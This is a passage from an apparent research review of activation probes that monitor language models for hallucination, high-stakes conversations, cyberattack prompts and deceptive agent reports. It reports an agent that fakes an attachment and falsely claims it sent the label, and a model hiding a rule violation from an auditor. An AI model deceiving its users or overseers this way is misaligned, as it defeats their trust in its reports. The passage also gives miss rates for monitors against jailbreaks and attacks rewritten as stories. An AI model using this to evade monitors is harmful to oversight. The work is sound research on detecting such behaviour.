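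A probe can also become less accurate when the error rate in its training data differs from the rate in the text it monitors. A probe trained on data with 50% errors will tend to flag too many answers where the real rate is 28% and too few where it is 70%. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found this problem in detectors that read text rather than activations. One detector was trained on a collection in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, and it predicted too many on data where they were rarer.

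If only the error rate changes and the scores are accurate probabilities, simple arithmetic can correct the scores. At the training data's error rate of 50%, a summary that scores 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 of containing an error. At a real error rate of 28%, its odds are 28 to 72, so the score should be 0.28. But the change in error rate explains little of the largest loss, on restaurant descriptions, where the two rates were 50% and 54%.

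Changing the task can reduce a probe's performance about as much as changing the author. The reduced training sets came from a test of this, in which Llama wrote all the answers and only the task differed between training and use.

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants | Trained on both other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | – | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
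| Dialogue | 0.93 | 0.84 | – | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |

On dialogue, training on a different task lowered the probe's performance by 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.11 for training on synthetic data. On restaurant descriptions, it lowered performance by at least 0.15, compared with 0.19. So performance can fall this much even when the model wrote all the training text. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have picked up quirks of its task, in which case training on many tasks might help. They also acknowledge that there may be no consistent signal of hallucination.

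This leaves authorship and the type of error. Llama's own errors were 1.8 times as likely to be unsupported additions as contradictions of the supplied text, while the synthetic dialogue set contained equal numbers of each. Additions were easier to detect at every layer. Random replacements may also produce cruder errors than a model makes. A score of 0.99 on synthetic restaurant data suggests that these errors were very easy to spot, so a probe could succeed on them without learning to find subtler ones. That would explain why training on organic errors carried over to synthetic ones in two tasks, while training on synthetic errors carried over poorly to organic ones.

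Authorship may not have caused most of the drop in detection. The probes trained on Llama's own answers scored 0.90 and 0.94 on human ones, which they could not have done if human text had changed Llama's activations beyond recognition. CH-Wang and colleagues also replayed the 13B model's answers through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, trained new probes on those activations, and found no significant difference in detection. The errors were therefore still detectable in the activations of models that hadn't written the text. But the training and test answers both came from the 13B model, so the experiment didn't test whether a probe trained on another model's text works on the target model's own. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) later tested probes across the outputs of different models and found that AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

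Still, the 2023 experiment can't measure the effect of authorship alone, because it lacks a third probe trained on edited Llama text. The training data for this probe would be restaurant descriptions that Llama wrote correctly, with the attributes changed in the same way as in the human descriptions. Any difference between this probe and the one trained on edited human descriptions would then come from who wrote the original text.

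### Later hallucination probes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a small modern version of the same comparison. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ready-made true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They subtracted the model's average activation on the true answers from its average on the false ones to get a direction from true to false. When they used this direction to score 447 true and 370 false answers that the model had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one from the ready-made answers, with a cosine of −0.095 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

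This striking failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues compare it with an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but that score comes from a full probe. In the base version of the model, the averaged direction alone scored 0.815. They also don't report how well the direction from generated answers works on generated answers. If that score is also low, there may be no single direction that detects the model's own mistakes, whoever wrote the training text. People wrote the supplied false answers, so these may also contain different kinds of errors from the model's own answers.

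Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that the AUROC of one of their detectors fell from 0.96 on supplied answers to 0.62 on answers Llama-3.3-70B generated itself. However, another table in the preprint lists the detector's AUROC on the supplied answers as only 0.64, which would mean the AUROC barely fell. I would not rely much on this result until somebody resolves the discrepancy.

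Better evidence on the role of authorship comes from probes that failed even though the model wrote all the text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B's own outputs in RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked hallucinations in answers to questions, descriptions of businesses and news summaries. They then tested the probes on new answers the model wrote to questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD. Training it only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD, also gave 0.51. Three more complex methods trained on all of RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

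Part of this gap may come from the labels, because humans annotated RAGTruth while another language model judged the SQuAD answers. Another part arises because the 0.80 was inflated. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions but only 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, regardless of what the text says. It had an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole dataset, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector at the time. A linear probe can apply the same rule, because it could identify business prompts from the activations without error.

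The linear probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69 when evaluated on each task separately, so the real fall was from about two-thirds to a half. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a milder case of the same inflation, in which a probe averaged 0.859 across RAGTruth's tasks and scored 0.894 when the tasks were pooled.

Other results also suggest that the type of error and the task format matter. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, and neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate method transferred reliably. The paper attributes this to differences in answer format and type of error between the datasets. Lee and colleagues compared the averaged directions from three datasets of supplied answers. The cosine averaged 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.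 Even with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on it, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the full dataset.

Probes seem to transfer much better when the kind of error stays the same. *HACK* (2025) studied errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, and used several different prompts to produce them. Linear probes trained under some of these prompts lost less than 5% when tested under another.

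Detectors trained on artificial errors can sometimes find real ones, but they may also raise many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained text-based detectors on peer reviews into which a language model had inserted errors, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. One detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without hallucinations, or about 250 reviews.

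## Hallucinations: probes that work on other models' text

The comparisons of edited and sampled text changed the author, the type of error and sometimes the task at once. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues changed little except the author, and their probes barely got worse. This is the strongest case so far for training a probe on another model's text. The type of hallucination also differs, since CH-Wang and colleagues looked for statements that the prompt didn't support, while Obeso and colleagues looked for names, dates and other details that are false or unverifiable in the real world.

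### Labelling names, dates and citations

The experiments used five chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model wrote long answers to thousands of questions about subjects such as people, court cases and scientific topics, and every question asked for as many specific details as possible. A single answer might cite both a real judge and a journal article that does not exist.

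Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer (mostly names, dates, numbers and citations) and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the researchers counted everything except "supported" as a hallucination. Claude occasionally listed an entity that wasn't in the answer, so the researchers discarded any they couldn't match to the answer's text.

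Each token gets the label of the entity it belongs to, and tokens outside any entity count as supported. This is a little unfair to the probe, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss.

The token loss applies to every token separately, while the entity loss applies only to the highest-scoring token in each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. By the end, one high score is enough to flag a false entity, but every token in a true entity has to score low.

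Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes and a stronger kind that changes the model slightly through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers to learn than W. The outputs of the changed layers then go into an ordinary linear probe.

If the developer leaves these changes on while the model writes, they also affect what it writes, so answers it wrote before the changes are no longer quite on-policy. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-8B with unrestricted LoRA changes won only 35.9% of the time against the original. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions raised the win rate to 52.8% and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004.

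The labels are decent but noisy. A person who checked 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it checked, so the pipeline missed only the errors it didn't pick out for checking.

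### Scores on Llama-3.3-70B

The table compares the probes with the best of three methods that measure the model's uncertainty, for example by sampling ten answers and checking how much their meanings differ.

| Test set | Best uncertainty method, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
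| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The training data included no medical conversations from HealthBench and no mathematics problems. The trivia scores are inflated because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

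These scores come from a probe trained mostly on other models' text. Llama-3.3-70B wrote only 9,000 of the roughly 25,000 training answers, and the other four models wrote the remaining 64%. The probe still worked well on Llama's own answers.

The probe is still not good enough to rely on. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5 and had it decline to answer. The accuracy of the answers Llama gave rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%. It therefore gave about 10 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 21 before.

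### Changing the author

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of the five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on the other models' answers using teacher forcing. The probe's AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the model's own answers.

Probes on larger models did better no matter which model wrote the answers, and every probe did better on answers written by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a small model hasn't learned and so can't recognise as true. Larger models also had more LoRA parameters, which may explain part of their probes' advantage.

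In the reverse situation, a developer has labelled answers only from another model and must train the probe on those before using it on the monitored model's own text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Small-24B. They trained one probe on Mistral's own answers and another on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. If this result holds generally, developers can reuse expensive labels, and the researchers released their datasets for this purpose. However, the comparison covers only one monitored model and one other model's text.

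The design avoids some of the problems with edited text. The prompts came from the same collection, and the same annotator labelled all the answers. Most importantly, one model wrote both the true and the false entities in each answer, often side by side. A probe therefore can't use authorship to tell true entities from false ones within an answer, as it could in the invented example where another model wrote only the chatbot's lies.

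The foreign text may also have been similar to the monitored model's own. All five are chat models of a similar generation, now well behind the frontier, and they were answering similar questions. Text written by a person, or by a model with a very different style, could cause a larger drop.

Noisy labels also make differences between probes look smaller than they are. Suppose a share α of the entities labelled false are really true, and a share β of those labelled true are really false. If these mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

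measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If both shares are 16%, which is roughly how often the human checker disagreed with Claude, a measured difference of 0.02 corresponds to a true difference of about 0.03. That is still small compared with the losses from changing the task.

Other researchers found similar results in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They trained a detector on each of four models, three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B, using that model's own trivia answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, so authorship seems to matter somewhat. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one trained on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four.

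*Grounding Probes* uses the activations of a separate model that reads the source passages, the question and the answer, not those of the model that wrote the answer. A single linear probe on this reading model scores answers by six other models. Leaving one answer-writing model out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02, even when none of the test prompts appeared in training. This suggests that the small loss in Obeso and colleagues' experiments doesn't depend on LoRA. However, the reading model wrote none of the training or test answers, so these results don't show whether a probe trained on other models' text works on the monitored model's own.

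The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. With the largest reading model, the probe's F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was 0.763 over all six authors, but about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. A developer may be able to train a probe on other models' text but still need some of the monitored model's own outputs to set the threshold.

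Developers can reuse labelled text across models, but they have to train a new probe, with its own w and b, for each model. *CHORD* (2026) applied detectors trained on one of three models with about 8 billion parameters directly to the activations of the other two. This was possible because the activation vectors had the same length in all three models, but the AUROC fell close to 0.5. Different models represent the same information along different directions.

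### Shared knowledge or shared ignorance

Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model. This is plausible, but the probes could also transfer because different models tend to lack the same facts. Suppose Llama generates a false birthplace for an obscure chemist, and Mistral hasn't learned the real one either. A probe on Mistral could then flag the claim just by detecting that Mistral lacks the fact.

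A probe could score well on the writer's errors by detecting only the reader's ignorance. Suppose the reader and the writer each get half of a set of facts wrong, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the facts. A probe that perfectly detects the reader's ignorance would flag 80% of the writer's errors and 20% of its correct statements, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between models hides an advantage of probing a model's own activations. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and on the full test sets a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

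On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, however, a model's own activations improved the AUROC. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gain was 0.015 to 0.034 on average across layers, and up to 0.081 at the best layer. A model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on mathematics questions of this kind. So a model's activations seem to contain some information about its factual knowledge that another model's lack, but ordinary tests can easily miss it. The evidence is indirect, because the probes were applied to questions rather than finished answers.

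The labels could also help probes transfer. Claude was instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims, and a claim it couldn't verify counted as a hallucination. A probe that detects obscurity would therefore agree with many of Claude's labels, whichever model wrote the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also did well on mathematics problems, where the labels depend on whether the final answer is correct.

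A single signal also may not cover all hallucinations. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on neurons associated with hallucination and tested them across six subject areas. Their AUROC was 0.783 in the subject area they were trained on and only 0.563 in other areas. Obeso and colleagues' probes did much better on unseen medical questions, perhaps because their training data covered many subjects. But when trained only on short answers, their probes scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short answers they had.

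### An invented name and an intention

Another model's hallucinations might be good training data, even though another model's lies are not, because any well-informed reader can recognise an invented name, while an intention to deceive may leave no trace in the text. None of these experiments tests this hypothesis directly.

Suppose the laptop chatbot says that the "Marlow Institute for Portable Power" tested the battery, and no such institute exists. A model reading this sentence may not recognise the name, whoever wrote the sentence. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in activation space that indicate whether a model knows an entity. A probe could learn to read such a direction from text by any author.

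Now suppose two other models each write that the battery lasts ten hours. One has made an honest mistake and the other wants to make a sale. If the prompt and the words are the same, a third model that reads them computes exactly the same activations in both cases. With z for the writer's internal state, x for the text and h for the reader's activations, information can only flow in this order:

z → x → h.

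When a model reads text it didn't write, its activations can't contain information about any part of the writer's state that didn't affect the text. When the chatbot tells the lie itself, its activations may include the computation that led to the lie, but a probe trained on text the chatbot didn't write had no examples of that computation to learn from.

Hallucinations vary in how visible they are in the text. Obeso and colleagues' data include the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, but only someone who knows the person's career can tell whether the date is right. The need for such knowledge would help explain why larger models make better detectors.

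An error can also be hard to recognise when spotting it takes reasoning rather than knowledge. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-9B to find errors in text that other models had written. The F1 was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries with a made-up detail, but 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicted what came before, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

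Some hallucinations also depend on the state of the model that wrote the text. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied questions that a model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be entirely factual. Different models often lapse on different questions. Of the questions that caused a lapse in either of two models, at most 36% did so in both, even though the comparison included only questions both models knew the answer to.

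Probes trained on a generic set of true and false answers always detected these lapses less accurately than probes trained on the model's own answers. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison is confounded. In the generic set, the true answers came from the original dataset and Mistral wrote the false ones, so a probe could tell them apart by who wrote them. The set also didn't account for whether the model knew the right answer.

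Hollinsworth and colleagues' FIBS probes are the best evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, because they detected lies about a hidden goal after training almost entirely on other models' text. Either the probes learned something about the writer's state from that text, or lying and reading a lie are similar enough that a probe trained on one can detect the other. A more direct test would be to train one probe on the monitored model's own text and another on other models' text, then compare them on false claims that the monitored model represents as false but other models represent as true.

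## High-stakes conversations: synthetic training data plus a few real samples

Like an invented name, the stakes of a conversation are mostly visible in its text, while an intention to deceive may not be. McKenzie and colleagues define an interaction as high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, for example when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. They trained probes on messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on text from six other sources. The probes ranked this text by stakes well, but at a low false alarm rate they missed more than half of the high-stakes cases. A few dozen labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probes.

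### Writing and cleaning the training text

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words, so a probe could have learned to detect those words rather than the stakes. They had GPT-4o first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same topic and with the same kind of people. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea (high stakes), and another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project (low stakes). GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. The final set has about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi, with varied tone, length and style.

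To remove ambiguous cases, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and give its confidence on the same scale. They dropped messages with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. To remove telltale words, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, and dropped the messages containing the words it relied on most. These words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

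The cleaning probably didn't remove every such clue. The bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, though the paper doesn't make clear whether this was before or after the cleaning. The finished probe also rated a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, then rated it low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". But the probe had learned more than a list of words, because it did far better on the outside test sets than a classifier that used only word statistics.

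### Six test sets from elsewhere

McKenzie and colleagues measured in several ways how far the test sets were from the training data. The KL divergence in the table compares word frequencies and is 0 when they are identical. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token, computed here with Llama-3.3-70B, the model they probed. The first row shows GPT-4o messages kept out of training.

| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Mean length in tokens | KL divergence from training text | Perplexity |
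|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GPT-4o's messages | – | 99 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
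| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 | 14.98 |

GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases. The results therefore cover only clear-cut conversations, but a deployed probe would have to score ambiguous ones too. Using the same labeller for training and testing also favors the probe, because learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes raises its score. Still, the labels seem reasonable. The researchers annotated 20 examples from each test set themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them, but with each other on only 78%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where many cases depend on cultural background.

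### Six ways of combining token scores

All the main probes read layer 31 of Llama's 80 layers. The researchers chose this layer by cross-validation on the synthetic data, repeatedly training probes on one part of the data and testing them on the rest.

The softmax probe, one of the six designs they compared, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. If s_t is the score of token t before the sigmoid, its weight is

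a_t = exp(s_t / φ) / Σ_r exp(s_r / φ),

where φ is a "temperature". A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. The researchers used φ = 5. For the laptop chatbot's five tokens, with scores of −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1, this puts a weight of 0.40 on the 4. The weighted sum is 1.02, which the sigmoid turns into 0.74, compared with 0.5 for the mean and 0.98 for the maximum. Another design, the maximum of rolling means, averages the scores in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

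The three best designs (attention, softmax and the mean) performed similarly. The two designs based on a maximum came close to them only on doctor-patient conversations, where a few specific words may determine how high the stakes are. The researchers used attention for most later experiments because it had the highest average score on the development data (separate examples from four of the test sources). Softmax scored slightly higher on the final test sets, and the plain mean worked best with fewer than about 100 training examples.

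### Why AUROC looks better than detection at 1% FPR

The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on messages GPT-4o wrote and averaged 0.916 over the six outside test sets, about as good as a separate language model of 8 to 12 billion parameters used as a monitor. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with about 55% for the best monitor, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversation.

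AUROC equals the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. A probe that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99. Most of the average comes from false positive rates that no developer would accept if each alarm affected a user.

The bell-curve formula from the invented chatbot example shows what to expect. An AUROC of 0.916 corresponds to class averages d = 1.95 standard deviations apart. The TPR at a given FPR is then

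TPR = Φ(d − z),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that leaves a share equal to the FPR above it. For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33 and the TPR is Φ(−0.38), or 35%. For an FPR of 20%, z is 0.84 and the TPR is 87%. So 43% is roughly what an AUROC of 0.916 should lead a developer to expect.

The 43% figure may even be optimistic for a new setting. To find the threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 1%, a developer needs labelled low-stakes examples from that setting, which may not be available. Some of the test sets are also too small to locate the threshold precisely. In MTS Dialog, 43 of the 86 examples are low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.3%.

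Whether 43% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 conversations are high-stakes. At an FPR of 1%, the probe catches 43 of them and raises 99 false alarms. At an FPR of 20%, it catches 87 by the bell-curve estimate, but raises 1,980 false alarms. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one blocked a user, but may be fine if a second monitor checks the flagged conversations, because it would process only about a fifth of the traffic.

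McKenzie and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a language model also scored the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using it on all of them. The researchers don't recommend this selection rule for deployment, because it suits test sets like theirs, where half of the examples are high-stakes. If only 1% are, almost all the conversations near the median are low-stakes.

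### Adding samples from the deployment setting

Four of the six test sources had a development split, a separate set of labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues treated these examples as samples from deployment and compared two ways of using them. They trained the probe that had learned from GPT-4o's messages for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on a random selection of the samples, half of them high-stakes. They also trained a new probe on the same selection alone. They ran each version five times.

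The mean AUROC was 0.91 with no deployment samples. McKenzie and colleagues report in their summary of the work that it rose to 0.94 with 32 samples and above 0.97 with 256. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore fell from 9% to 6%, and then to below 3%.

The only reported metric for this experiment is AUROC. If the bell-curve formula holds, the TPR at an FPR of 1% would rise from 33% to 45% with 32 samples and to 63% with 256. The improvement may therefore matter more in practice than the change in AUROC suggests.

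With few deployment samples, the probe trained first on GPT-4o's synthetic messages performed much better than the one trained on the samples alone. The gap narrowed as the number of samples grew, but it remained at 256 samples.

Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked slightly less well than training on them one after the other. In the mixed version, the researchers included each deployment sample five times so that the 8,000 synthetic messages would not outweigh the deployment data as heavily. Even with this repetition, 32 samples made up only 2% of the training data and 256 made up 14%.

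Probes trained on GPT-4o's messages missed many high-stakes cases in the ToolACE test set where the request looked routine. For example, an agent that looks up stock prices for a financial company may be in a high-stakes situation because someone could trade on the answer. A few labelled examples could help the probe learn what counts as high-stakes in that setting.

The figure of 32 samples may not apply generally. The probes did worst, relative to the other monitors, on the Mental Health posts, where they raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" This source had no development split, so nobody tested whether a few samples would fix this. The samples were also balanced and free of ambiguous cases. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, a developer would have to look through about 1,600 to find the 16 high-stakes examples needed for a balanced set of 32.

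The comparison with other monitors is also somewhat uneven. The researchers report that the probe with 256 samples beat every baseline, including the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. But for Llama they used the development data only to choose a prompt, and they did not fine-tune any of the language-model monitors on the same samples. The paper also gives the prompted Llama's mean AUROC on the test sets as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, so it is unclear how many samples the probe needs to beat it.

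Before adaptation, the probes also consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's ratings, so a developer would have to reset the threshold as well.

### A change of setting more than a change of author

McKenzie and colleagues see the drop in performance from synthetic to outside data as an estimate of how a probe might perform when on-policy examples of a behavior are scarce. This is reasonable as a rough guide, but the drop doesn't measure the effect of authorship, because Llama wrote neither the training text nor the test text. Users, doctors and other language models wrote the test sets, so the experiment takes a probe trained on one outside author's text and tests it on text by several others. The topic, length and format also change between training and testing.

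The perplexities fit this reading. Llama's perplexity was higher on the GPT-4o messages used for training than on four of the six test sets, so most of the test sets were more predictable to Llama than the training text. Perplexity is only a crude measure of how foreign a text is to a model, though, because it also depends on length. Longer texts give the model more context for its predictions, and the Aya prompts average just 23 tokens.

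Training on text the monitored model did not write matters little for a probe that monitors user messages, since the model doesn't write those in deployment either. But success with high-stakes messages is only weak evidence that GPT-4o's text could be used to train a deception probe, which has to detect something about the monitored model's own state.

High stakes do not reliably indicate deception either. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with deceptive behavior by Llama-3.3-70B in several existing datasets. Deception rose with the stakes in some datasets and showed no clear relation in two others. In one dataset, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception became less common as the stakes rose.

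### Longer prompts and new attacks at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced similar differences between training and test data with their cyberattack probes, which read users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

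The table shows some of their results. The false alarm columns give the share of harmless prompts that each classifier flagged, and the other columns give the share of attacks it missed.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% |
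| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% |

Here, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts but missed almost nine in ten long attacks. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, criticize it for raising false alarms on long inputs.

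This can happen through dilution. Suppose an attack is 200 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 4 and every other token scores −1, and the probe gives each attack token 100 times the weight of a token outside the attack. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 96% of the total weight and the weighted score is 3.8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the attack gets only 2% and the score is −0.9, so the probe misses it.

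Training on long prompts as well cut the share of missed long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, another case where text from the right setting made a large difference. But the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the attack. But taking a maximum can raise false alarms on long prompts, because the probe has hundreds of thousands of chances to raise one. One probe that took maxima over single tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

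Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best design performed about as well as the rolling attention probe. Separately, they tried accepting the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the overall error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

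The choice of threshold also had large effects. The researchers set it on validation data that differed from both the training and the test data, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. In an earlier version, they had counted it as 50 times as bad. With that weighting, the rolling attention probe's false alarm rate on short prompts was 0.21% instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%.

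None of these measures solved the problem of deliberate attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Labelled samples help less with attackers than with new kinds of document, because an attacker can change the prompt again once the probe has learned to recognise it.

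## Agents: replaying one model's trajectories through another

A probe normally reads the activations of the model it monitors. *AgentDecept* (October 2026) instead replayed other agents' trajectories through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained probes on GLM's activations to detect deceptive reports by those agents. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on trajectories from Gemini, which outsiders can't probe directly because Google doesn't release its weights. This suggests that one model's activations can help to judge another model's transcript, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect deception by GLM itself or read Gemini's internal state.

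### Labels that a reader can check

The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail and Amazon, under pressures such as a compliance notice or a broken file. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

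Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every trajectory three times, and at least two verdicts had to agree. It distinguished three kinds of deception:

- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts.
- Concealment leaves out an important fact that the agent already knew.
- Equivocation uses evasive or downplaying language about a problem that the agent had already seen.

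None of these labels depends on the agent's intentions. Even "knew" means only that the agent had received the information before it wrote its report. The labels therefore resemble Hollinsworth and colleagues' contextual falsehoods, which a reader can recognise from the transcript alone. This makes the task well suited to a probe on a different model.

An agent writes its message and its code together, before it sees the result. If the agent claims to have deleted all the emails but the code fails to delete them, the error appears only after the claim. GLM's activations there can't reflect the error, because they don't depend on later tokens. On the claim itself, the probe can at best detect signs that it is premature.

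### The test on Gemini's trajectories

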